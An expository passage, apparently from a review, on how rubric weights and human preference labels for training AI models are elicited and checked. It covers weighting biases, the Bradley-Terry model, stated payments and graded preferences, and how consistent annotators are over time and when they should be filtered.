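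In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined the weights people had set in 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and programming tasks. They asked five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.5, whether each criterion was essential. In the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, the correlation between the weights and the votes averaged 0.195, and in ten it was negative. The simulated experts could be wrong, and a weak negative correlation can arise by chance when a rubric has few criteria. But the result suggests that developers shouldn't assume that experts' weights reflect even the criteria's order of importance.

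Wrong weights often make little difference to the final ranking. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' weights and the correct weights gave different best options in only 3 of 40 cases. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures in PowerPoint, tried twelve sets of weights, and every resulting ranking had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found the same order of three agents under four alternative weightings. The two AI evaluations compare averages over many tasks, however, whereas a reward has to distinguish between similar responses to one prompt. A model in training can also learn to produce whatever the weights overvalue.

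### Equal weights, split criteria and proxies

Three other biases on Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's list can affect rubrics. One is the equalizing bias, which gives all criteria similar weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* illustrates the effect with a question about the capital of France. Suppose the rubric gives equal weight to three criteria: the answer is correct, has a heading and ends in a friendly way. A wrong answer with a heading and a friendly ending gets 2/3, and a plain "Paris" gets 1/3. Labels such as "Essential" and "Optional" don't necessarily prevent this. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights, four "Optional" criteria (1.2 in total) outweigh an "Essential" one. A 10-point limit has a similar effect, because even a criterion about a lethal dose can count for at most ten times as much as a one-point criterion.

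One remedy Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend is to rank the criteria before giving them numbers. For a rubric whose criteria are either met or unmet, the swing question would be, "If a response met none of these, which one would you want it to meet first?" A rubric author could answer this on a form, without an analyst present.

The splitting bias is the tendency to give an objective more weight when it is described in more detail. Suppose a doctor would give 10 points each to accuracy and empathy. If the rubric divides empathy into acknowledging the patient's fear, using warm language and offering support, the doctor may give each of these 6 points, which makes empathy worth 18. The remedy is to set the weights in two stages, first for the broad objectives and then for the criteria within each one. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for financial spreadsheets, does something similar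 with its 129 criteria. Each category has a fixed share of the total, so adding a criterion takes weight only from the other criteria in its category.

Rubrics can also be lopsided because nobody can list every possible mistake. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) points out that they usually have many criteria for what a response should include and only a few for what it should avoid. A model can then gain points by adding material, so its answers become padded and less accurate. The paper proposes having an AI judge raise the penalty for each mistake until the penalty at least cancels what the response could gain by including more. This may require a weight several times higher than the highest in the original rubric.

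Proxy bias is excess weight on a measure that stands in for the real objective. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and tone 0.4, but accuracy is hard to check, so a rubric counts citations instead, from zero to five. If going from zero to five citations typically raises accuracy by only a quarter of its range, and citations have no value in themselves, their weight should be a quarter of 0.6, or 0.15. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.27 for citations and 0.73 for tone. Someone who gives citations the full 0.6 weights them more than twice as heavily as they should, and a model trained on the result will learn to cite more.

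Montibeller and von Winterfeldt advise analysts to avoid proxies, or to model how a proxy relates to the real objective and weight the objective instead. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) takes a similar approach for AI agents that write code. A language model assigns the initial weights, which can overemphasise secondary behaviour. The method then searches for weights that rank past attempts in the same order as their actual results. This requires known results, and for a task such as writing a letter of condolence, the only result available may be another person's judgment.

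## Is it enough to know which response is better, and not by how much?

Criterion weights determine how much one improvement to a response counts relative to another. A developer also has to weigh improvements to different responses, because training that helps a model with one prompt may make it worse at another. A choice between two responses to the same prompt provides only ordinal information, which tells us which response is better. Cardinal information also includes the size of the difference, just as finishing times in a race show how far apart the runners were as well as their order.

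Knowing the order of responses is sometimes enough, as when a developer generates four and keeps only the best. But a language model's responses vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose one model always gives an adequate response to a medical question, while another gives an excellent response nine times in ten and a dangerous one otherwise. People who rank these three responses in the same order may still disagree about which model to use.

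### How decision analysts measure strength

Decision analysts can settle this with the probability equivalent method described earlier. They give the excellent response a utility of 1 and the dangerous one a utility of 0. Suppose someone finds the adequate response for certain just as good as a gamble with a 95 per cent chance of the excellent response and a 5 per cent chance of the dangerous one. The adequate response then has a utility of 0.95 for that person. The second model has an expected utility of only 0.9, so the first is better. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as it is on a thermometer, but it doesn't affect the ratios between differences in utility. For this person, going from dangerous to adequate adds 19 times as much utility as going from adequate to excellent.

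Trade-off questions, described in the previous section, measure one improvement in units of another. Analysts can also ask directly how strong a preference is. In the MACBETH method, surveyed in *On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH* (Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick, 2004), people describe differences in value only in words, and the analyst derives numbers from these judgments. Some evidence suggests that people can compare differences in this way. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) gave the same judges six tasks, four of which involved comparing one pair of stimuli with another. A single set of scale values could account for the answers to all six.

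MACBETH has also been tested without an analyst present. In *Valuing health states* (Oliveira, Agostinho and colleagues, 2018), 243 people valued 25 states of health in a web survey, using both MACBETH and a version of the time trade-off. The average values from the two methods were strongly correlated but differed substantially for some states. People gave many logically inconsistent answers with both methods, so the task was still difficult with MACBETH, even though it does not ask for numbers.

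The remaining method is to ask how much money an improvement is worth.

### Identical choices, different models

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no training method can always find the model a developer prefers using only choices between responses to the same prompt. The proof needs only two prompts and two models.

Suppose one prompt asks for the dose of a drug and another asks for a wedding toast. Model A gives the right dose but a dull toast, while Model B gives a vague dose but a lovely toast. Anna, who runs a health service, and Ben, a speechwriter, agree that A's dose and B's toast are better, but they disagree about how much each improvement matters.

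| | Value of the better dose | Value of the better toast | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 1 | A |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | B |

Anna and Ben make the same choice on each prompt, so their data are identical. A training method that has only these data must pick the same model for both, and one of them will get the wrong model. Collecting more of the same choices would not help.

The result holds only when there is a trade-off. If a third model could give both the right dose and the lovely toast, choices would be enough to identify it as the best. Trade-offs may be common, however. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model on choices, and the penalty rose on 27 of them from start to finish, although the average penalty fell. Some of these increases could be due to overfitting, and a different training run might have avoided them.

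Anna could supply the missing information without giving a number, by saying that she prefers model A. That is also an ordinal judgment, but about whole models. But real models differ on countless prompts, and Whitfill and Slocum think it might take someone weeks to decide between two of them.

Rubric scores also don't show how much a better response matters on one prompt compared with another. On HealthBench, a perfect response scores 1 whether the user has hay fever or a heart attack, so averaging the scores treats going from 0 to 1 as equally valuable in both cases. Doubling every model's score on the heart attack prompt could change which model has the higher average, although adding a constant to those scores would not.

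The strength of a preference can also differ between people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that populations with very different preferences can produce identical comparisons. If 60 people slightly prefer one response and 40 strongly prefer the other, the choices split 60 to 40, as they would if everyone felt equally strongly.

### Does the Bradley-Terry model recover strength?

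The standard reply is that choices do reveal strength of preference, given enough of them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that wins 73 of 100 comparisons scores 1 point higher than its rival, and one that wins 90 scores 2.2 points higher.

This assumes that annotators' judgments are equally noisy on every prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use a more general formula:

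P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)/q))

q is the amount of noise on that prompt. Doubling both the difference in value and the noise leaves the probability unchanged, so we can learn only their ratio from choices. The table shows what happens when a trivial difference is easy to see and an important one is hard to see.

| Difference between the responses | True difference in value | Noise (q) | Better response wins | Bradley-Terry difference |
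|---|---|---|---|---|
| One has an obvious typo | 0.5 | 0.1 | 99% | 5 |
| One misses a dangerous drug interaction | 5 | 5 | 73% | 1 |

The drug interaction matters ten times as much as the typo, but the Bradley-Terry model gives the typo five times as much weight. This is because choice frequency measures how easily annotators can tell which response is better, not how much better it is.

Using doctors as annotators would reduce the noise on the second prompt, but it wouldn't solve the problem. If the doctors all spot the drug interaction, the better response to each prompt wins nearly every time, and the frequencies no longer distinguish a typo from a danger to life. Whitfill and Slocum make the same objection using the example of a spelling mistake and incorrect medical advice.

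Developers seldom know how often people would prefer one response to the other, because most pairs get only one judgment. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs. For example, it can learn that responses with typos nearly always lose. But this only improves its estimate of how often a response would be preferred, not of how much better it is.

Whitfill and Slocum also make a less convincing argument against the Bradley-Terry model. They recorded how much annotators would pay for better responses, and found that the amounts clustered more tightly around zero than a logistic distribution would. But in the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic distribution describes the noise in a comparison, and the true differences can vary from pair to pair in any way.

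### Asking annotators what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators for their dataset, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience. The annotators put the better of two responses on top and entered the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one, though no money changed hands. In some tasks, they instead valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

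The annotators made more than 25,000 of these judgments and reported that each took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain choice. A list of common data structures received a high value, 6.34, when the alternative was "#NAME?", which looks like a spreadsheet error. A slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family" received a low value, 0.13.

The most direct test of the theorem used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on choices led to the model they preferred in 83 per cent of 401 cases, and training on stated values did so in 90 per cent. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, stated values were right 92 per cent of the time and choices 33 per cent. Choices were usually enough to find the right model, but stated values corrected a good share of the failures.

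Whitfill and Slocum then trained a small chatbot, Mistral-7B, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model. They also trained it with a version of DPO that fits the difference between two responses' implied scores to the stated value. The table shows how both methods did on held-out pairs and on Arena-Hard, a test that compares a model's responses with GPT-4's.

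| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on stated values |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the pair as the annotator did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where the difference was mainly substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference was mainly style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on stated values succeeded more often on matters of substance and less often on matters of style than the model trained on choices. But both models were close to chance overall, and the results depended heavily on the training penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, training on stated values gave 65 per cent agreement and training on choices gave 50 per cent. With a stronger penalty, both gave 34 per cent, well below chance.

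The two methods also use different formulas, so some of the gain may come from the formula rather than the extra information. Repeating the training with the values shuffled between pairs would show how much. Another experiment replaced the stated values with the exact score differences from a reward model, and the resulting chatbot earned 50 per cent more reward than one trained on choices. This suggests accurate strength data would be valuable, but annotators don't provide data of that quality.

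### What can go wrong with money

Answers in money have well-known faults, including anchoring and insensitivity to scope, where the sum barely rises with the size of the benefit. A reference improvement worth 1 also gives annotators an anchor. Answers in the experiment on causes of death were similarly insensitive, and hardly changed when the comparison loss was 100 times larger.

Suppose correcting a medical error is worth 100 times as much as a small improvement in style, but an annotator offers $20 for the correction and $5 for each improvement in style. One model corrects the error and another makes five improvements in style. If we count the annotator's choices, the second model wins by five to one. It also wins if we add up the dollar amounts, by $25 to $20, although its improvements are worth only a twentieth as much as the correction. If it had made only three improvements, it would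 still have won on choices, but the first model would have won on dollar amounts, by $20 to $15. So dollar amounts can be better than choices even when they greatly understate differences in value, but they don't guarantee the right answer.

Whitfill and Slocum's checks on the data weren't designed to detect insensitivity to scope. Their strongest result was that a model trained on the stated values predicted held-out values with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on choices. This shows that the values follow a pattern a model can learn, but if annotators were insensitive to scope, that would be part of the pattern. A better test would be to ask some annotators what they would pay to correct one factual error and others what they would pay to correct five.

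Wealth matters too, since $5 means more to a student than to a surgeon. Whitfill and Slocum deal with this by dividing each annotator's values by their standard deviation. If one annotator's values are $1, $2 and $3 and another's are $10, $20 and $30, the two sets become identical. This removes the effect of differences in wealth, and of any tendency to exaggerate all hypothetical payments by the same factor. But if the second annotator offered more because they were given medical questions, it also removes information the developer wanted. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would largely prevent this, but a project that sends medical questions to doctors can't do that.

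Annotators also judge what a response is worth to them, though they may not have the illness or legal problem it addresses. The developer would have to tell them whose benefit to consider.

### "Slightly better" and "much better"

A cheaper way to measure the strength of a preference is to ask annotators how much better the chosen response is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, they rated it as slightly better, better or much better than the other. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually discard these grades before training. Meta used them for Llama 2 but dropped them for Llama 3 because they helped less as the amount of data grew.

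Developers who keep the grades have to turn them into numbers. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three ways of doing this:

| Method | "Slightly better" | "Significantly better" |
|---|---|---|
| Margin: training pushes the score difference above | 1 | 3 |
| Scaling: the penalty for the pair is multiplied by | 1 | 3 |
| Soft label: the probability that the response is better is set at | 0.75 | 0.95 |

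Afsharrad and colleagues had the reward model learn the boundaries between grades from the data, instead of using these numbers, which nobody had measured. The main version of their method had the best average in 7 of 12 comparisons with the other methods they tested. On held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade 30 per cent of the time and came within one grade 73 per cent of the time.

Gains from the grades themselves are small or uncertain. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports 91.5 per cent for both plain choices and margins, and 92.7 for scaling. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used the grades "slight" and "clear" only to rank each annotator's own choices, so it did not have to assume that two people mean the same thing by "clear". This improved the result on a newer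 version of RewardBench by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Ranking choices by how many of four annotators agreed improved it by 3.0 points.

Agreement is another form of choice frequency, and these benchmarks score only whether a model ranks responses in the right order, so their results don't show that agreement is the better measure of importance. A reward model that also accurately measured how much more a drug interaction matters than a typo would not score any higher for it.

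### Do annotators mean the same thing by "much better"?

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, agreement between annotators' graded choices was only 0.489 before filtering, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, then removed pairs on which these three still differed widely or averaged near zero. Agreement rose partly because this filtering discarded judgments that conflicted.

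Annotators also use the grades differently from project to project. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that the combined judgments of annotators from the vendor Scale AI were most often "better", while those from another vendor, Translated, clustered around no preference. They suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that Translated's prompts were easier because they came from an older collection. Neither explanation is enough on its own. Scale AI also labelled *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where the judgments clustered around no preference. The programming prompts came from the same older collection as Translated's but received strong judgments.

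Khorasani and colleagues used the *HelpSteer3-Preference* data to test whether strong grades predict what other annotators will choose. When all but one of a pair's annotators slightly preferred the same response, the remaining annotator chose it too in 96 per cent of cases. When their preference was stronger, the remaining annotator did so in 100 per cent of cases. But the dataset's filter guarantees the 100 per cent, because it excludes pairs whose grades are more than two points apart on the scale from −3 to 3. If two annotators answer 2 and a third answers −1, for example, the pair is excluded. The test would have to be repeated on the unfiltered judgments.

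### Comparing one choice with another

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea behind MACBETH to avoid asking annotators for grades. The annotator looks at two preferences, which may concern different prompts, and says which is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, training pushes the score difference between A and B above the difference between C and D. This supplies the comparison across prompts that was missing from Anna's and Ben's data.

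The first results are encouraging, but the labels came from an AI model, GPT-4.1-mini. A model trained with its labels on 5,000 preferences beat one trained on plain choices 62 per cent of the time, as judged by a reward model. A model trained with margins from the dataset's own scores won 57 per cent of the time.

Human annotators could say which of two preferences is stronger without much extra reading if they were asked right after judging both pairs. The wording would matter, because annotators could take "stronger" to mean either that the choice was easier or that more was at stake. A developer who wants to know about the stakes could ask, "If only one of these two users could get the better response, which user should it be?"

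## How consistent is one annotator over time?

An annotator who calls response A much better than response B may prefer B next week. Most labelling jobs would not detect this, because they show each pair to one person once. When developers check quality, they usually measure whether different annotators give the same answer. Test-retest agreement measures one annotator's consistency, as the share of repeated items on which that person gives the same answer again.

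Annotators can agree with their own earlier ratings much more closely than they agree with each other. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate how similar two AI responses were, from 1 to 5. When people saw a pair again at least 12 items later, their two ratings never differed by more than one point. Ratings of the same pair by two different people differed by more than one point 16 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of similarity. People who disagree with each other but are consistent over time probably have different standards. If they contradicted themselves as often as they contradicted each other, their disagreement could be just error.

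### Ways to check

Repeating an item is the simplest of several checks. Another uses a dominated option, which is no better than the alternative on any criterion and worse on at least one.

| Check | What the annotator sees | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated item | The same pair again | No firm preference, a slip or a change of mind |
| Reversed repeat | The same pair with the responses swapped | Any of these, or a habit of favouring one side |
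| Reworded item | A question with the same meaning in other words | The answer depends on the wording |
| Transitivity | Three responses to one prompt, two at a time | Random errors or shifting criteria |
| Dominated option | A response beside a copy that someone has made worse | Inattention or a misunderstanding of the task |
| Identical pair | The same response on both sides | Inattention, or a habit of favouring one side if there is no tie button |

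An annotator who always clicks on the left will choose the same response whenever a comparison is repeated in its original order, so those repeats can't reveal the habit. When the order is reversed, the annotator will choose the other response every time. Random errors lower agreement equally on both kinds of repeat, so a developer who uses both kinds can tell the two problems apart.

Transitivity means that preferences aren't circular. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes testing for it instead of retesting annotators, because retests cost extra and may take place when people are tired. But an annotator who guesses at random will often pass. When an annotator compares three items in pairs without ties, six of the eight possible patterns of choices are transitive, so a guesser passes 75 per cent of the time. With ties, 13 of the 27 patterns are transitive,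 and the pass rate falls to 48 per cent.

When ties aren't allowed, an annotator who has a settled order of preference but departs from it in one choice out of five will pass a transitivity check 84 per cent of the time, while a guesser will pass 75 per cent of the time. The same annotator will give the same answer to 68 per cent of repeated items, compared with 50 per cent for a guesser. Amidei concludes that the transitivity check is unsuitable without ties, which rules it out for many labelling jobs.

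An annotator can also make intransitive choices without answering at random. They may prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is kinder, and make the same three choices next month. For this reason, Amidei considers the transitivity check less suitable for general criteria such as overall quality, which is what annotators are usually asked to judge in preference labelling.

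### What does 68 per cent agreement mean?

The 68 per cent retest result mentioned earlier comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which people compared responses to their own ChatGPT questions. Ten of the 87 participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their previous answers, and preferred the same response in 51. Agreement was 73.9 per cent (34 of 46) when they had originally called their preferred response "much better" and 58.6 per cent (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

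A single answer is more reliable than these figures suggest, because a repeat gives error two chances to appear. Suppose that people have a usual answer to each pair, and give it with probability p. They agree with themselves if they give the usual answer both times or the other answer both times:

test-retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.8, agreement is 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68. So we would expect 68 per cent agreement from people who give their usual answer four times out of five. The same calculation gives a p of about 0.85 for "much better" and 0.71 for "slightly better". These figures are approximate because participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a disagreement even though it wasn't a reversal.

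The formula also assumes that every pair is equally uncertain. Agreement would also be 68 per cent if people had completely firm preferences about 36 per cent of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5). In that case, a developer would want to keep the labels for the firm pairs and discard the others. Showing each pair a third time wouldn't distinguish the two situations, because people would give three identical answers 52 per cent of the time in both.

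With 75 comparisons, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 57 to 79 per cent. The gap between "much better" and "slightly better" could be due to chance. The 57 to 79 range is itself too narrow if the ten people differed in how careful they were, because the comparisons are then not independent.

How many repeats would give a precise answer? For a margin of 2 points at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the number is

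1.96² × 0.68 × 0.32 / 0.02² ≈ 2,090

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, in different sessions if possible and with at least 20 other items in between. At 5 per cent, a job with about 42,000 labels would supply the 2,090 repeats. At their example price of $0.50 per label, the repeats would cost about $1,045.

### Similar items are not repeated items

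Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, neither of which included planned retests. They searched for pairs of similar items that the same annotator had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9 per cent). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a user's request is, 240 of 673 pairs were inconsistent (35.7 per cent).

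These rates don't measure test-retest disagreement, because many of the inconsistent pairs contain different responses. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had the same prompt, but only 65 had the same response. In the other 71, the annotator scored two different responses, one of which may have been better. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that produces many such pairs. Participants wrote an opening message and scored responses from up to four models on one screen. They then continued the conversation with the model they had scored highest, which gave two responses to each later message.

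One PRISM annotator thanked the chatbot for its advice and gave scores of 100 and 50 to two identical replies, which mentioned investing. People don't usually open a conversation with thanks, so this was probably a later message, for which PRISM showed two responses from one model. The identical replies may therefore have appeared side by side and been scored seconds apart. The difference in scores would still be odd, but it wouldn't measure change over time.

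When Ghafouri and colleagues repeated the PRISM analysis with a larger pool of 43,933 pairs, the share that were inconsistent rose to 54.9 per cent at the same similarity threshold. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, and the four responses on an opening screen can form six pairs, so the opening screens alone could supply up to 48,066 pairs. If most of the pool came from those screens, the 54.9 per cent mainly shows that people gave different scores to different responses, as they were supposed to.

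The 44 PRISM cases described earlier don't provide a rate either, since all of them were selected for being inconsistent.

PluriHarms comes closer to a test of reworded items. It had seven pairs of similar requests, but Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three equivalent. In the other four, one request was more harmful, so an annotator could be right to score them differently. For example, one request asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. On the three equivalent pairs, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of cases and by more than 30 in 17 per cent.

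When the same annotator scored a request twice, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 24 per cent of cases for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but in only 5 per cent for two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied. The average harm score for the Goldman Sachs questions was 6 out of 100, and scores near the end of a scale have little room to differ, so the lower figure doesn't show that annotators had firmer views on those questions.

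The four unequal pairs work somewhat like a dominated-option check. In 8 per cent of cases, annotators scored the less harmful request more than 15 points higher than the more harmful one. But a single researcher decided which request was more harmful, and some annotators may have had reasons to disagree.

### Why are some judgments more stable?

Inconsistency is common in other language tasks too. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), people repeated four such tasks and answered more than a quarter of the items inconsistently. But some retests produce almost perfect agreement. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and came across the same phrases again weeks or months later. The expert gave them the same labels 99 to 100 per cent of the time.

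The obvious difference is that grammar has rules, so the expert could work out the same answer each time. The Latin phrases were also unusually repetitive. The expert was correcting a parser's labels, and if the parser suggested the same labels each time, anchoring may have raised the agreement further.

The same person can also be consistent on one question and inconsistent on another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) studied an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Preference labelling seems closer to labelling the segments, since annotators must decide what matters in a response as well as notice what it contains.

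Part of the difference between studies comes from how researchers count agreement. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, the repeat ratings look nearly perfect because every one was within a point of the original. The ratings were exactly the same in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, or 67 to 79 per cent. Repeating a rating out of five is harder than repeating a choice between two options, so these annotators were still fairly consistent. But changes of one point can be enough to reverse a choice. An annotator who rates two responses 4 and 3 today and 3 and 4 next week has changed each rating by only one point, but would now choose the other response.

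Similarity may also be an easier question. In each round of the study, people saw two pairs of identical responses, and they gave the maximum rating in 46 of 48 judgments. Swapping the responses in a repeated pair doesn't change how similar they are, so a habit of favouring one side can have little effect on the answer. People also repeated their judgments in the same session, when they might still remember them, instead of three days later.

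Incomplete reading could be another source of inconsistency. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of responses so people had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three of the 300 participants judged each pair. Participants went back to the prompt or a response in 54 per cent of trials, most often to the response they ended up choosing. They also tended to skip the ends of responses, especially those they rejected. As a group, they showed no preference for the first or second response.

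People who disagreed with each other had read almost the same share of the words as people who agreed (57 and 58 per cent). This gives little support to the idea that someone who usually decides halfway through a response might choose differently on a day when they read further. Going back and forth between the responses was more common among people who disagreed, so it was a better sign of difficulty. The study did not repeat any pairs, so it can't show whether they would also have been inconsistent over time.

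A changed answer may also be an improvement. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares people's labels for the same texts before and after a long labelling job. If annotators learn to recognise something they used to miss, their test-retest agreement will fall even though their labels have improved. A developer who wants to measure error should therefore compare answers that were all given after the training period.

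### Few researchers repeat items

Public evidence on how consistent annotators are over time comes from very few studies. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites the review in *Consistency is Key*, which found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported retesting annotators. Companies may run retests without publishing them.

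Harvey and colleagues also interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and very few of them had measured test-retest agreement. One asked, "Like, check over your own work? I don't know that that's ever been done." Most did calculate agreement between annotators, often because they thought others would expect it. Two of the researchers saw a distinct benefit in retests. One called them "low-hanging fruit" for assessing an annotator's quality, and the other thought they were particularly important for subjective tasks, because people's understanding of what they are labelling changes as they work.

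Consistency is hard to measure partly because nobody has agreed how long to wait before repeating an item. People may remember their answer after ten minutes, and may have changed their minds for good reasons after three months. A developer could repeat some items later the same day and others a week later. If agreement is much higher on the same day, memory is probably inflating it, although real changes of mind within the week would produce the same gap.

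### Consistent for the wrong reason

Harvey and colleagues call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result is correct. An annotator who always chooses the longer response is perfectly reliable and, like the one who took "helpful" to mean "informative", will pass every check that uses repeats. The developer can detect this habit with a dominated option, but only if the worse response is longer. The developer could create such an option by adding a false sentence to a good response instead of deleting a true one.

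Very high consistency may even be a warning sign. Shvets also had three families of language models label the myths, and none showed the human expert's regular pattern of stable divisions and unstable labels. Shvets suggests that if the labels in supposedly human annotations are as stable as the divisions, they may have come from a model. One expert and three myths are too few to establish such a test, but the worry is reasonable, since some researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed had struggled to stop crowdworkers from using language models.

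### Should developers drop inconsistent annotators?

Removing a few annotators who guess has only a modest benefit. Their answers add no information, but random errors mostly shrink the estimated score differences and leave the responses in the right order.

Dropping inconsistent annotators can distort the results more if their views differ from the rest. Suppose ten people judge whether a joke is harmful. Four are certain that it is. The other six think it probably isn't, but answer "harmful" one time in ten. On average, 54 per cent of all answers will be "not harmful". The six each have a test-retest agreement of 82 per cent, so a developer who requires 90 per cent will drop the majority for being less certain, and the remaining four will agree unanimously that the joke is harmful.

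In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The more consistent half gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of requests. In a simulation that drew five annotators at a time, 17 verdicts changed when all five came from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they all came from the less consistent half. Using a random half would probably have changed some verdicts too, and without that comparison it isn't clear how many of the changes were due to consistency.

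There is a more serious problem with how they measured consistency. For each type of harm, they took the variance of one annotator's scores for different requests and divided it by the variance of random selections of that annotator's scores. This doesn't involve any repeats. Consider two annotators who score five requests about cruelty to animals:

| | Scores | Variance | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
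| Annotator 1 | 95, 100, 100, 100, 95 | 6 | 0.006 |
| Annotator 2 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 800 | 0.8 |

The ratios assume that random selections of either annotator's scores have a variance of 1,000. The second annotator looks much less consistent, but may have scored the requests by how graphic they were, and might give exactly the same scores next month.

The measure also makes strict annotators look more consistent. If scores run from 0 to 100 and average m, their variance can't exceed m(100 − m). That maximum is 2,400 for the second annotator, whose average is 60, but only 196 for the first, whose average is 98. Dividing by the variance of random selections corrects for people who use little of the scale on every topic, but not for people who score harmless requests near 0 and almost every request on a harmful topic near 100. The ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with annotators' average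 harm scores, and the scale's upper limit may explain part of this.

Demographic, political and psychological traits explained very little of the variation in the ratio, so dropping annotators with high ratios wouldn't obviously exclude a particular group. It would still exclude people with a more permissive view of harm, even if they annotated carefully. Developers who want to know what the public considers harmful would then learn only what its strictest members think. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether this kind of filtering improves the reward model.

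Filtering annotators on genuine retests would avoid the problem with the ratio, but judging one annotator fairly takes many repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 each. With 20, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. Among annotators whose true agreement is 68 per cent, about 7 in 100 would match their earlier answers on ten or fewer of the 20, which is no better than guessing. The consequences for annotators can be serious. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers blamed annotators for low agreement, rejected their work and refused to pay them, although the instructions may have been the cause.

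Developers can drop items instead of people. After its retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" judgments, which left 291 pairs for training and testing. This keeps everyone's views in the data but removes weak preferences even when they are real. It also makes the test easier, so the model's accuracy of 72.8 per cent is weak evidence of how it would do on close comparisons.

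A safer policy is to drop annotators only for failing checks that have a right answer, such as identical pairs and clearly dominated options. Someone who calls two identical responses very different is making an error, not expressing an unusual view of harm. The developer can then use repeats of contested items to estimate how much random error the labels contain. Before dropping any annotators, the developer can compare the majority verdicts with and without their labels, and look closely at the reasons if the verdicts mostly change in one direction.

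## What do a second method and a review of one's own answers add?

Asking about the same preference in a different way might reveal that an annotator always prefers the longer response, which retests can't do. Decision analysts call this triangulation. They measure a preference by two or more methods, compare the results, and ask the person to resolve any conflict.

In the earlier example, accuracy, which ranged from 60 to 100 per cent, was weighted against tone. Swing weighting gave accuracy a weight of 0.6 and tone a weight of 0.4, which implies that the decision maker would let accuracy fall from 100 to 73 per cent to get the best tone instead of the worst. The analyst then asks about that trade-off directly, and the decision maker refuses to go below 87 per cent, which implies weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The analyst shows them both answers. The decision maker may realise that 73 per cent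 accuracy means more than a quarter of the claims are false, or that they had forgotten how rude a tone of 1 would be. They then revise one or both answers.

### What a conflict can reveal

We can write each answer as a sum of three parts:

answer = value + method effect + error

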